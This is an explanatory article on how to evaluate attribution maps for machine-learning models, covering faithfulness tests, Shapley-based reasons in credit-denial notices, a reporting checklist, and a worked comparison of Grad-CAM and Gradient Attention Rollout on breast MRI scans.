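A test can match the intended claim and still need controls to show that it gives bad maps bad scores. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong map that outperformed leading methods on existing tests.

### Choosing reasons for a credit denial

Shanklin and colleagues use credit denials to show how a purpose can narrow the choice of test. A US lender that rejects an application must give the applicant the main reasons or explain that they can request them. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

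In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo (2022) propose a method for selecting the reasons listed in a rejection notice. They compare the rejected applicant with a reference applicant whom the model would approve. They calculate each factor's Shapley value for the log-odds of default, using the reference applicant's values to fill in for omitted factors. The notice lists the factors with the largest Shapley values.

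Shanklin and colleagues prove that this procedure ranks notices of a fixed length in the same order as a weighted variant of Sensitivity-n. They then ask which of the procedure's choices can be justified by the purpose of a notice.

It can partly justify the choice of reference. Nair and colleagues allow several references, including a profile with typical values among approved applicants and the closest point at which the model would approve the applicant. Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the approval threshold, because the notice should explain why the lender rejected the applicant instead of approving them, and show where they fell short. One of the CFPB's two example methods also compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score.

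But many applicants are close to the threshold, and the main reason for a rejection can change depending on which of them the rejected applicant is compared with. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated a rejected applicant who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of their available credit. Using the same model, they compared this applicant with two groups of applicants who had barely passed. In the comparison with a broad sample, the delinquency contributed most to the worse score. In the comparison with applicants who had more similar delinquency histories, and who used 27% of their credit on average, revolving credit contributed most.

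The purpose of a notice also doesn't determine how to treat factors that act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when both are present. Delinquency adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley calculation divides the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If that figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

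Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone does not always work. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, fixing only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither gets any credit. For the same reason, the occlusion map of model A gives no credit to x1 or x2.

In this example, extending the list to four reasons would avoid the problem, because the notice would then name all four factors, however the lender ranked them. The CFPB does not set a number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help. How joint effects are treated matters when there are more candidate factors than the notice can name.

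### Matching the test to the claim

Researchers comparing attribution methods can make the same kind of choice by writing down, before they run any tests, what they want to learn from the map.

| Claim | Suitable test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Each number is the effect of removing that feature alone | Infidelity with single removals | Effects of several features together |
| Added together, the numbers predict the effect of removing a set | Infidelity at several set sizes, or Sensitivity-n if only relative effects matter | Errors in the few highest-ranked features |
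| The model needs the top-ranked features | AOPC or comprehensiveness | Whether those features are enough |
| The top-ranked features are enough for the prediction | Insertion or sufficiency | Whether the model needs them |
| The top-ranked features contain information about the label | ROAR or KAR | Whether the original model used that information |

Occlusion satisfies the claim about single features by definition, provided it uses the same fill and removal unit as the test, so a comparison is useful mainly for measuring how closely a faster method approximates occlusion. If features duplicate each other, Recursive ROAR is the better choice for testing the claim about information in the data.

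### Running the comparison

1. Fix the class and the target score, preferably a logit, and use them for every map and test.
2. Fix the removal unit, such as a pixel, tile or word, and how to combine the attributions within it, including whether to keep their signs.
3. Choose several fill values that fit the claim, and keep the results for each separate.
4. Include a random order, an edge filter and a random solid block of the same size. The block matters most if some methods produce smooth maps.
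5. Repeat every random part of the experiment with new seeds. For AOPC, this may mean new random fills. For ROAR, it means training new models.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) shows why the class and the fill matter. It tests seven attribution methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as having no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. Some methods make a separate map for each class, while others make one map for all classes. When Grad-CAM's maps were averaged over the three classes, its deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 of a random order. Comparing its original maps with those of a method that ignores the class would therefore give Grad-CAM an advantage. The averaged version also used absolute gradients, so losing the class information may not explain the whole change.

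When patches were filled with an extremely dark value, no method was clearly better than random order, because every method's interval overlapped with the one for random order. With three other ways of removing patches, Grad-CAM clearly beat random order. Someone who used only the dark fill could have wrongly concluded that none of the maps were useful.

To compare two methods, researchers should calculate the difference between the methods' scores on each image and then average the differences. This removes the variation that comes from some images being easier to disrupt than others. *What Pixels Are Enough?* does this and computes 95% intervals by bootstrapping, which means recalculating a result on 10,000 samples drawn with replacement from the original images. It also corrects its p-values for the number of comparisons, since with enough comparisons some differences will look significant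 by chance.

*A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) applies corrected paired tests to the difference between each method and a random map. Some methods could not process the largest images within the time and memory limits, so the study compares pairs of methods only at sizes that both could process. Otherwise, a method might look better because its results left out the difficult cases.

An overall average can also hide the fact that a method works for only a few classes. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) therefore reports deletion results for each of nine classes as well as a bootstrap interval for the mean, using 198 images for each of three seeds. A bootstrap over images estimates how much results vary with the choice of images, but not how much they vary between training runs. If the seeds produce different models, a report should give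 the result for each model.

### What the reporting checklist leaves out

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution maps. Most of it concerns how researchers made the map, including the model output, the feature unit, the reference input and the random seeds. Two items cover the evidence that the map is good:

- R8 asks for at least one of two checks by Adebayo and colleagues: randomising the model's weights, or training it on shuffled labels. The map should change in both cases.
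- R9 asks for at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. For faithfulness, researchers can choose infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, ROAR or KAR, or insertion and deletion. A stability measure records, for example, how much the map can change when the input changes slightly.

Both items are useful, although a map that never changes would be perfectly stable and tell us nothing about the model.

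R9's main weakness is that it treats the faithfulness tests as interchangeable. A researcher could run ROAR and deletion, get opposite rankings and satisfy the checklist by reporting only the favourable ranking. Elsewhere in the survey, Sarpong and Commey recommend using several different tests and reporting any disagreement between them, but R9 does not require this.

The checklist also omits the test's fill value, control rankings and intervals for the test scores. It does include a reference input, but this belongs to the attribution method and may differ from the test's fill. In one of the survey's sample reports, Integrated Gradients has an insertion score of 0.74 on an image classifier. The report gives no score for a random order, so a reader cannot tell whether 0.74 is good.

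When two attribution methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey suggest checking that both explain the same output at the same level of detail, comparing their reference inputs and definitions of a missing feature, and measuring their approximation errors with a longer run. Researchers can use the same checks when two tests disagree. If the disagreement remains, they should report which methods changed places in the ranking and how the tests differed.

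### A report with two conflicting tests

The breast MRI study provides a realistic example. Suppose a researcher wants to choose between Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines a transformer's attention weights across layers and uses gradients to make the result specific to a class. The researcher wants to know which method better finds the patches the classifier needs, and which better finds patches that are enough for its prediction.

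Early deletion tests the first claim by removing up to 30% of the patches, and insertion tests the second. Poolpol and colleagues ran both on 116 scans. They used attention masking, which stops the transformer from using a patch at all and so needs no fill value. These are the scores with the published 95% intervals:

| Map | Deletion, first 30% (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
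| Random | 0.173 (0.161–0.185) | 0.505 (0.471–0.539) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.117 (0.108–0.127) | 0.637 (0.605–0.669) |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.110 (0.103–0.118) | 0.621 (0.591–0.652) |

Gradient Attention Rollout scores better on deletion and Grad-CAM scores better on insertion, but their intervals overlap on both tests. The methods could still differ in quality, because both explained the same scans and an interval for the paired difference could be much narrower. The published intervals are also wider than necessary, because Poolpol and colleagues calculated an interval for each of the three classes and averaged the endpoints. If the class intervals are equally wide, the combined interval is about 1.7 times too wide, since errors in separate classes partly cancel.

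There is no clear winner across fills either. Over a complete deletion test, Gradient Attention Rollout led by 0.001 with the extremely dark fill. Grad-CAM led by 0.004 with each scan's minimum intensity and by 0.010 with an extremely bright fill. The two tied with attention masking.

The researcher could report the result like this: "On this classifier, both methods found patches that affected the prediction more than randomly chosen patches did. Gradient Attention Rollout scored better on early deletion and Grad-CAM scored better on insertion, but the published intervals do not establish either difference. Without a random-block control, we cannot tell how much of either method's advantage over random patches came from the shape of the removed region."

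If paired intervals excluded zero on both tests, the report could also recommend Gradient Attention Rollout for finding patches necessary for the classifier's prediction and Grad-CAM for finding patches sufficient for it.
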